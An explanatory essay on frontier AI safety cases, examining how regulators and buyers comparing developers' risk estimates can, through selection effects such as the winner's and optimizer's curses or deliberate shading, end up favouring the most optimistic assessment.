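# When regulators compare competing safety cases, does selection reward the most optimistic?

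## What is a safety case, and when are competing ones compared?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them before decisions to build, license or operate something that could kill people. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, in industries that had mostly assured safety by following fixed design rules. Critics objected that those rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

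Safety cases are now spreading to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses almost the same definition as older industries, a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". AI developers do not yet meet that standard, and some admit it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

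AI developers also compete with one another. If approval, contracts or public trust go to the company whose safety case shows the least risk, the winner may be the one that understated its risk the most. This can happen without any dishonesty, through a statistical effect called the winner's curse, or because a company deliberately lowered its risk figures.

### Who writes the documents, and what is in them

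A safety case must conclude that a system is safe and justify that conclusion, whereas a risk report can set out the evidence on the system's risks without reaching it. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for managing risk across all its models. A developer can follow its framework fully and still lack a safety case, because the developer must also show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

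Buhl and colleagues describe three steps: the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and makes the decision. The case consists of an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which these apply.

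In an invented example, a company called Harrow wants to sell access to a model called Finch through its website for one year. Its claim is that Finch adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than fifty people. Its argument is that a novice would need help with five laboratory stages, and that Finch cannot get a novice past the third. Its evidence is a trial in which forty novices with Finch did no better at the fourth stage than forty without it, and a report from outside testers who spent two weeks trying to get round the model's refusals. A reviewer could challenge any part of this case, objecting that the trial is small, that two weeks may be too short, or that the person to worry about is perhaps a trained biologist.

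Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, though most practitioners think they do. Critics in the older industries say safety cases can give false assurance, since a good one is hard to write and review.

### Stated risk, true risk and optimism

The stated risk is the probability or level of harm that a developer gives in its document, which for Harrow is 1 in 100,000. The true risk is the probability that a fully informed assessor would give. Suppose that the true risk for Finch is 1 in 20,000. A document is optimistic if its stated risk is below the true risk, whatever the cause, so Harrow's is optimistic by a factor of five. If Harrow's staff believe their figure, they have made an honest error. If they privately believe the risk is 1 in 20,000, or kept the trial small because they expected a larger one to go badly, they are shading.

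On Harrow's figure, the chance of a year without an attack traceable to Finch is at least 99.999%, and on the true figure it is 99.995%. A year without such an attack is very likely on either figure, so experience would hardly ever reveal the difference, and whoever judges the document has to judge its reasoning.

Real documents are often vaguer than Harrow's. Buhl and colleagues sketch a numerical objective, in which a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is already unacceptable. But according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically compare test results with capability thresholds and estimate what the model can do, without estimating the risk itself. The claim about risk is then implicit, because the company treats the risk as acceptable if the model stays below the threshold. Such a document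 can be optimistic even if every number in it is correct, since optimism can affect where the threshold is set or how much effort goes into the tests.

### Four settings

How much a developer gains from optimism depends on what the reader of its document compares it with.

Under **threshold approval**, an authority judges each applicant alone against a fixed standard, and any number may pass. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and three developers state risks of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000. All three pass, and the developer with the lowest figure gains nothing from having it. However, a developer whose honest estimate fell just above the limit would have a strong reason to find a lower one.

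**Comparative selection** means that an authority ranks the applicants and accepts only the best, as when a ministry awards one contract or a regulator issues two permits. Under comparative selection, Harrow wins because its risk estimate, 1 in 100,000, is the lowest. If the true risk of all three models is 1 in 20,000, the authority gains no extra safety and has picked the developer whose estimate has the largest error.

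**Company policies that judge risk relative to competitors** need not involve any authority. A developer considers how much danger its model adds beyond that from its rivals' existing models, and sets its safeguards accordingly.

**Rivalry for public trust** has no appointed judge either. Customers, investors, journalists and prospective staff read the published documents, or read about them, and form a view of which companies are careful. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits. A company can earn that premium by being careful, but readers who cannot check the evidence may also give it to the company with the most reassuring prose.

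### How a rival's weak safeguards become a reason to lower one's own

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, start from marginal risk, the difference in risk between a world with the model and some baseline without it. The baseline can be human performance, the models of an earlier year, or the company's own previous model. It can also be a competitor's model, which is the choice that worries them. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, they found at least six that allowed this comparison, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

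The clauses varied in strength. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed for loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and said it would press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, had more conditions. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that it might adjust security levels if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security.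 Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon referred more loosely to what a model adds to existing tools.

The reasoning has some force. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, Harrow's expensive guards on Finch may prevent very little, and they drive away customers. But Harrow has to get three judgements right to act on that reasoning.

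Harrow must first establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Harrow must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which is hard because rivals keep many of them confidential. Finally, it must show that total risk would not rise. For misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, total risk grows with the number of people exposed. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky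 model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double that chance.

Even with perfect judgements, when each company measures itself against the least careful rival, that rival sets the standard for the industry, and one defector can quickly lower the others' standards. Standards can also fall slowly. If companies in turn take ten decisions that each raise total risk by 5%, total risk ends up 63% higher, even though each company calls its own step small. Older industries use relative standards that have the opposite effect. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

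Harrow's safety case can be misleadingly optimistic even if it reports the added risk from Finch quite accurately, because the added risk is low only when the baseline risk is high. Harrow can also make itself look safer by overstating how dangerous its rivals are, and competitive pressure biases its judgement in that direction.

Williams and colleagues analyzed policy texts, and they report no case in which a company had lowered its safeguards under such a clause. Companies also revise these texts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its safety rulebook was out of date and that the company was rewriting it.

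### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union has the most demanding regime. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and release the model only if it is. Before release, they must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a Model Report with "a detailed justification" for that decision, which makes the report a safety case in substance.

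The Code limits how well an official could compare several such reports, because signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which need not mean the same thing at two companies. Signatories must also add a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This gives the AI Office a basis for asking how often such estimates have been wrong.

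The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release. The office's powers apply afterwards. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code does allow exemptions based on comparisons with other models in two places. A developer need not meet the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, which applies the logic of the company clauses in an official text. A developer that shows its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a qualifying reference model is also exempt from some duties, including giving outside evaluators free access after release. Nor must it publish summaries for that model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.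 In both cases the developer compares its model with only one other, and nobody ranks all the competing models.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. The resulting documents are closer to risk reports than to safety cases, because the law is built on disclosure and does not make release depend on a persuasive argument. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's Model Reports for Europe also serve as the transparency reports that California requires.

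The United States has a voluntary federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

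Inside the companies, staff and executives make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI says it treats a model's test performance as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out. Both practices work against optimism. Its September 2026 guidelines go further for training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜 (Bu), reports that someone outside the group that wrote the safety argument looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, the training team must answer that report, and each senior reviewer holds a veto. OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published the guidelines.

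Anthropic's published plans were similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic committed to writing an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. It also reports that high-risk decisions go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest. In autumn 2026, both companies announced that outside evaluators would work inside them.

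### What governments and companies have proposed

Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it has no statute behind it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They include the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, independent checks on companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to halt deployment. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when a public body's assessment of a model differs from the company's own. A developer's optimism would come to light in such a case, but at present the institute could only disagree.

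American proposals move in the same direction. On the same day, California published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that neither these nor two related federal proposals are law. One federal plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), argues that AI has "no common measuring stick". Under this plan, federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and set required safeguards for each level.

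Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI has since called for shared limits, with every developer required to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. The proposal doesn't specify where the limits would be or how a developer would qualify to continue.

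Some people who want AI development slowed don't think the slowdown should rely on safety cases. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which third-party auditors can stop a company whose argument fails to convince them. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If that is right, a fixed threshold offers less protection against optimism than it seems to, because how firmly it holds depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

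### No authority ranks AI safety cases

As of early December 2026, no authority ranks AI safety cases against one another. No current law, code or voluntary agreement provides for such a ranking, and neither do the proposals. The proposals would strengthen threshold approval by having the state, rather than the companies, write the standard and by giving someone other than the developer the power to refuse approval.

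Threshold approval is only partly in place. In Europe, the developer writes the criteria, applies them and reports the result, and the regulator can step in later. At least six companies' policies contained relative-risk clauses in late 2025, with no reported use. Companies already compete for public trust wherever they publish their safety documents, though no one tracks which company is ahead.

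Comparative selection is missing so far, but it could arrive without a new safety law because governments already buy AI by contract. The federal hazard-scale plan cites nearly $200 million that the Pentagon spent in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, and criticizes the lack of an AI equivalent to the safety reviews and independent testing that a new weapon must pass. A buyer that added a safety score to its tender would be ranking safety documents. Supporters of a common hazard scale want it for setting firm thresholds, but it would also give that buyer a single measure for the ranking.

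## Can honest assessments understate risk once one is selected?

If a buyer ranks safety cases and takes the one with the lowest stated risk, that figure will tend to be below the true risk, even if every developer reports its best estimate. Honest estimates can be too high or too low, and a developer whose estimate happens to be too low is more likely to win.

The best-known case is the winner's curse in auctions. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) explains that bidders may value an item correctly on average, but some guess too low and others too high. The bidder who guesses highest usually wins, and its error is often larger than the margin it left between its estimate and its bid, so it overpays. Thaler (1988) distinguishes two forms of the curse, using companies that bid for tracts of land on the advice of their experts. In the first, the winner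 pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, so the company is disappointed even if it makes a profit.

The milder form also applies to safety cases. A company that overpays for land loses its own money, so it has a reason to bid lower next time. But a developer that wins with a risk figure that is too low keeps the contract, while the buyer and the public bear much of the extra risk.

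Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the effect occurs even without bidders. If one decision-maker estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated. They named this the optimizer's curse.

A short proof appears in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019). In terms of risk, it runs as follows. Let A be the system with the lowest stated risk and B the system that is truly safest. A's true risk is at least as high as B's, because B is the safest. A's stated risk is no higher than B's, because A has the lowest figure. So the gap between true and stated risk is at least as large for A as for B:

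true risk of A − stated risk of A ≥ true risk of B − stated risk of B

Nobody picked B for its figure, so B's gap averages zero over many honest assessments, and A's gap must average zero or more. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, and whether or not the errors are independent.

In a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the problem lies in the naive estimate of the chosen option's value, not in the choice itself. If three systems are equally risky, a buyer loses nothing by taking the one with the lowest risk figure, but believing that figure could lead it to accept a system when it would have rejected all three had it known the true risk.

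### Three equally risky systems

Suppose three developers offer systems that each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Their assessments are honest, but the errors are large and independent, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of such assessments fall between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. In a typical round, the three stated risks are about 1 in 140, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 7,000, and the buyer chooses the system with the stated risk of 1 in 7,000.

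The figure of 1 in 7,000 follows from a result in Smith and Winkler's paper. When three options have equal true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate beats the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average. One standard deviation is a factor of ten here, so the lowest stated risk is too low by a factor of 10 to the power 0.85, which is about seven. (These are averages of factors, or geometric means. A few very high estimates would dominate an ordinary average.)

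The winning developer's risk estimate is lower than the true risk unless all three developers overestimate, which happens one time in eight. The winning estimate has a 40% chance of being too low by more than a factor of ten.

The understatement grows with the number of applicants. With five, the winner's expected error rises to 1.16 standard deviations, and the lowest stated risk is typically about 1 in 14,500. With ten, the error rises to 1.54 standard deviations and the lowest stated risk is typically about 1 in 35,000. A buyer who invites more developers would see the winning figure improve each time and could easily credit the competition, even though the systems are no safer than before.

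The same arithmetic applies within a company. If Harrow tried ten sets of safeguards on Finch, tested each one honestly and submitted the set with the best result, its safety case would contain the lowest of ten noisy risk estimates. The regulator would see only that safety case and might not know about the other nine sets.

### When some systems really are safer

The selected assessment tends to understate risk most when the systems are equally risky, because the ranking then reflects only error. If one system is much safer than the others, it will usually be selected because it is safer, and its assessment is as likely to overstate its risk as to understate it.

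Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three evenly spaced options to measure how quickly the curse fades, but an error in their simulation model made it fade too fast. Their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations when the options are one standard deviation apart. The table below gives the corrected values and translates them into the example with errors of a factor of ten.

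| Ratio between neighbouring true risks | Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | Typical understatement by the winner | Chance that the safest system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all equal) | 0.85 | 7 times | 33% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 3.5 times | 73% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.2 times | 98% |

In the second row, the true risks might be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even with risks this far apart, the winning assessment understates the risk by a factor of 3.5 on average, and the buyer picks the wrong system more than a quarter of the time. Both figures depend on how far apart the true risks are relative to the size of the assessment errors. Competing developers that use similar methods and safeguards probably belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

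### Errors that applicants share

Competing developers may also make the same mistakes if they use the same public tests, hire the same outside evaluators, or make the same assumption about how skilled an attacker would be. Shared errors weaken the winner's curse, because an error that lowers everyone's risk estimate equally doesn't help anyone win.

Smith and Winkler give an example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, of two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too favourable, and the decision-maker will pick an option with such an estimate. If the errors are always the same, the chance falls to 50%, and the chosen estimate is correct on average.

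For normal errors, *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values* (Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju, 2009) splits each error into a part shared by all the applicants and a part unique to each. The choice depends only on the unique part, whose standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of (1 minus the correlation), so the winner's average understatement, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by exactly the same factor. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) had already shown how to derive correlated cases from the independent one.

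With a true risk of 1 in 1,000 and errors of a factor of ten, the lowest stated risk is typically:

| Applicants | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,900 |

The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks because it averages over many rounds, in which the shared error sometimes raises the estimates and sometimes lowers them. A regulator overseeing one generation of AI systems gets a single round. At a correlation of 0.75, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of a factor of about seven. If it is one standard deviation too low, the three applicants' figures cluster around 1 in 7,300, and the lowest is typically about 1 in 19,000. The figures would also be fairly close to one another, and a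 reader could mistake that agreement for confirmation, even though comparing applicants cannot expose an error they all make.

### A fixed limit has the same effect

Threshold approval does not reward the lowest figure, but it still selects on stated risk, because it accepts applicants whose figures fall under the limit and rejects the rest. The curse can therefore still apply.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and a group of developers offer systems with a true risk of 1 in 316, about three times the limit. With the same honest errors as before, about 31% of the developers will state a risk below the limit and pass. The developers that pass state a risk of about 1 in 4,400 on average, which understates the true risk by a factor of 14. That is twice the understatement in the contest between three equal applicants. All of these systems should have failed, and each one that passed did so only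 because of a large error in the developer's favour.

Marks (2013) named the effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*. A satisficer takes any option that is good enough, without looking for the best. Marks defines the curse as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold, and calls it the most general of the three curses. It can occur without rival bidders or a list of options to rank. A ranking can be treated as a special case in which the runner-up's estimate is the threshold the winner has to beat.

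How much a passing safety case understates risk depends on the system's true risk. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, the system passes 84% of the time, and the safety cases that pass understate its risk by a factor of only about two. Safety cases that pass a fixed limit are therefore least reliable for the systems that regulators most needed to reject.

Better testing also makes safe developers more likely to pass and unsafe ones less likely, even when no one shades a figure on purpose. If the developers with a true risk of 1 in 316 ran better tests and cut their typical error from a factor of ten to a factor of about three, their pass rate would fall from 31% to 16%. For the developers at 1 in 10,000, the same improvement would raise the pass rate from 84% to 98%.

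### Stricter selection widens the gap but picks better projects

A regulator that noticed this pattern might tighten the limit in response. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) worked out the effect of this in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, a study of roads and railways. They were replying to Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects and had argued that planners' forecasts must be deceptive because honest errors would scatter evenly around zero and the recorded errors do not.

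In their model, each project has a true payoff and a forecast that is correct on average across all projects. A decision-maker is more likely to build a project when its forecast is higher. Other considerations can affect the decision too, so long as the forecast has some influence. From this they derive four propositions:

1. Among the projects that go ahead, forecasts exceed true payoffs on average, although forecasts for the whole pool do not.
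2. Raising the required payoff makes this gap larger.
3. If the error simply adds to the true payoff, the gap is largest for the projects with the lowest true payoffs.
4. If better projects tend to get better forecasts, the selected projects are better on average than projects picked at random, and raising the requirement increases that advantage.

The third proposition matches the example above, where assessments of the riskier systems that passed had understated the risk by a factor of 14, and those of the safer ones by a factor of two. Researchers can also test the proposition using only the projects that went ahead.

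The second and fourth propositions can both hold at once, though they seem to conflict. Suppose half the applicants have a true risk of 1 in 316 and half have a true risk of 1 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, about 27% of the systems that pass have the higher risk, the average true risk among those that pass is about 1 in 1,100, and a typical document understates its risk by a factor of 3.3. If the regulator tightens the limit to 1 in 10,000, the share with the higher risk falls to 12% and the average true risk halves to about 1 in 2,200, but the typical understatement rises to a factor of nearly nine. A regulator that judged this reform by comparing claimed risks with results would conclude that it had made things worse.

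Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the gap could be in practice, using the 461 road and rail investments that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create simulated forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. When the standard deviation was 0.5, both gaps grew to around 30%.

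They then copied the list until it held 4,610 projects and selected only a tenth of them, with errors of 0.4. True costs were almost 40% above the forecasts, and forecast benefits were almost 30% too high. The gaps grew quickly when they selected a smaller share. Even with considerable noise in the forecasts, the projects selected in the runs with 100 winners had a much higher true ratio of benefits to costs than the list as a whole.

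Selection among honest forecasts could produce overruns of about the size seen in real projects, where published surveys report averages between 0% and 50%. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, because planners may well deceive too, and other evidence suggests that some do. Similarly, if approved AI systems turned out to be riskier than their developers had stated, that alone would not prove that anyone had deliberately understated the risk.

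The paper notes that an estimate needs only some influence on a decision for the curse to arise, so the curse would also affect competition for public trust, where customers and journalists weigh safety claims loosely among many other things. The paper also notes that projects that reach the public have usually survived earlier rounds of screening. An AI company may likewise drop or delay a model whose early safety results look bad, in which case its published reports already come from a selected group.

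### Where stricter selection stops helping

The fourth proposition claims that selected projects beat random ones, and that a stricter requirement always increases the advantage. The first claim holds whenever the errors are independent of the true payoffs. The second is weaker, because whether it holds depends on how common very large errors are.

Work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people select on it, shows that the effect of selection depends on how common extreme errors are. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) covers independent errors whose extremes are very rare, as with the normal distribution. If there is no ceiling on how good an option can be, stricter selection keeps raising the true value of the selected options, without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows what happens when extreme errors are more common than extreme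 true values. A very high score is then nearly always the result of a very large error, and very strict selection produces options no better on average than no selection at all.

Results can be even worse if the size of the error depends on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that under a power law, which makes huge errors fairly common, better scores can go with worse true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the options with the highest scores are the worst. Something similar could happen with safety cases if the riskiest systems are also the hardest to assess. A developer whose system no one can test properly could then honestly produce the lowest risk estimate of all the competitors.

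The size of the errors is therefore a central question, and for rare catastrophes they could be very large. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) modelled a researcher who ranks threats to humanity and reports the worst. Selection there favours the highest estimate, so it exaggerates risk instead of understating it. Based on the spread of expert opinion, titotal assumed errors with a standard deviation of a factor of 100, and found that the top threat out of 100 was typically overstated by a factor of 60,000. That result depends heavily on an assumed distribution of true risks, which titotal admits nobody can check.

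In the same model, titotal also mixed 50 well-studied threats, whose estimates had errors of a factor of ten, with 50 speculative ones, whose estimates had errors of a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically appeared 175 times more dangerous than the top well-studied one, although the well-studied one was really four times more dangerous. Ranking favors the noisiest estimates, so a buyer looking for the lowest risk in a large field would have the same problem in reverse and would tend to pick a developer with thin evidence over one with good evidence.

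### When nobody approves

In all of these cases, someone selects. A related effect applies where developers can release a system without anyone's approval, as most AI developers can. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The other disagrees and sprays the particles, which affects everyone.

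In their model, several unbiased agents who want the common good estimate the value of the same action, with independent errors, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the estimation error, a single agent would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the most optimistic estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth.

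The developers in the earlier example would behave in the same way. Suppose three of them each plan to release the same kind of system, with a true risk of 1 in 316, and each has promised to proceed only if it estimates the risk at less than 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one proceeds is 67%. An official approver that took each developer's estimate at face value and compared it with the limit would not lower this chance.

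An approver does better if it uses all the estimates. If it averaged the three (again as factors) and applied the limit to the average, the chance of wrongly letting the systems through would fall to 19%. This works only when the systems are alike and the errors are independent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, including sharing evidence, holding a majority vote and deferring to an existing institution. Agents who cannot communicate can instead raise their own standards for acting. Under the model's assumptions, a group of four does best if each member acts only when its estimate is at least one standard deviation better than break-even. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that such caution would have held back useful dissenters such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors more readily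 than the failures.

The most optimistic AI developer would decide when a dangerous kind of system first appears. Because some companies' policies contain relative-risk clauses, that release could also lead companies that had judged the risk more accurately to relax their safety requirements.

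## When does a developer gain by understating risk, and can a sceptical regulator undo it?

A developer can shade, or deliberately state a lower risk than it believes, rather than rely on a lucky error to produce the lowest figure. The three developers in the earlier example have equal true risks of 1 in 1,000 and honest errors of a factor of ten. If all three are candid, each has a one-in-three chance of stating the lowest risk. If one divides its honest estimate by ten, its chance rises to 63% and each candid rival's falls to 18%.

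If all three developers divide their stated risk by ten, each again has a one in three chance of being selected, so none gains an advantage. The lowest stated risk, typically 1 in 7,000 when everyone was candid, falls to 1 in 70,000, although the systems are as dangerous as before.

| Rivals that shade tenfold | Developer's chance of winning if candid | Chance if it shades tenfold | Gain from shading |
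|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 63% | 30 points |
| One | 18% | 44% | 26 points |
| Both | 11% | 33% | 22 points |

Understating risk improves a developer's chance of winning the contract whatever its rivals do, so all three may do it even if each would prefer an honest contest. Fear of punishment could deter them, but if a regulator catches only one in twenty developers who understate risk, the penalty must be six times the contract's value to cancel a gain of 30 percentage points in the chance of winning.

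The gain also depends on how noisy the honest assessments are. If only one developer understated its risk tenfold, it would win 48% of contests when honest errors were typically a factor of 100, and 87% when they were about a factor of three. Better testing methods therefore make a given understatement more valuable, unless they also make it easier to catch.

A fixed limit shifts the temptation to understate risk, making it strongest for developers whose true risk is just above the limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer whose true risk is 1 in 316 passes 31% of the time if it is candid and 69% if it understates its risk tenfold. For a developer at 1 in 10,000, the same understatement raises the pass rate only from 84% to 98%. A rival's understatement also does not directly harm a candid applicant, since both may pass.

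### Reading silence as bad news

A regulator can work all this out too and need not take the documents at face value. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. They can also conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst consistent with the label, the seller does best to disclose the exact number, even without competitors.

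In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The decision-maker adopts "extreme skepticism" towards anything missing, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

A regulator could apply this to Harrow's safety case for Finch, with its five laboratory stages. If Harrow reports test results for only four stages, the regulator should assume that Finch gives real help with the fifth. Harrow can foresee this, so it should publish the fifth result unless it is as bad as the regulator would assume.

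For this to work, the seller's statements must be true and easy to check after the sale. Grossman contrasts the name of a doctor's medical school, which a patient can look up, with the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. Safety cases contain both kinds of statement. A regulator can confirm that Harrow gave forty novices access to Finch and that outsiders spent two weeks trying to get around its refusals, but it cannot confirm Harrow's figure for the yearly risk of an attack, because a year without one would prove almost nothing.

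Grossman's remedy for quality that nobody can verify is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product breaks down. Buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a warning about quality. Warranties suit cars, whose breakdowns are easy to see, but they suit rare catastrophes badly, because a developer could promise to pay for damage far beyond its assets and would probably never have to.

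For scepticism to work, the regulator must also know that the developer has the result. If Harrow never ran the fifth-stage trial, it can truthfully report that it has no result. A regulator that cannot tell whether Harrow skipped the trial or hid the result has to treat both cases alike. If it treats them leniently, Harrow has a reason not to run tests that might go badly. A required list of tests would help, because the regulator could then count any missing result against the developer.

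Milgrom acknowledges that the full result depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version of the model, the buyer cannot absorb everything, so the seller reports only the few most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each omitted item is no better than the worst one shown. A small regulatory team reading a long safety case is in a similar position, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many items the seller had to choose from.

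### Rivals as inspectors

Rivals might expose what the regulator misses. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a shrewd decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one condition that guarantees full disclosure, which is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.
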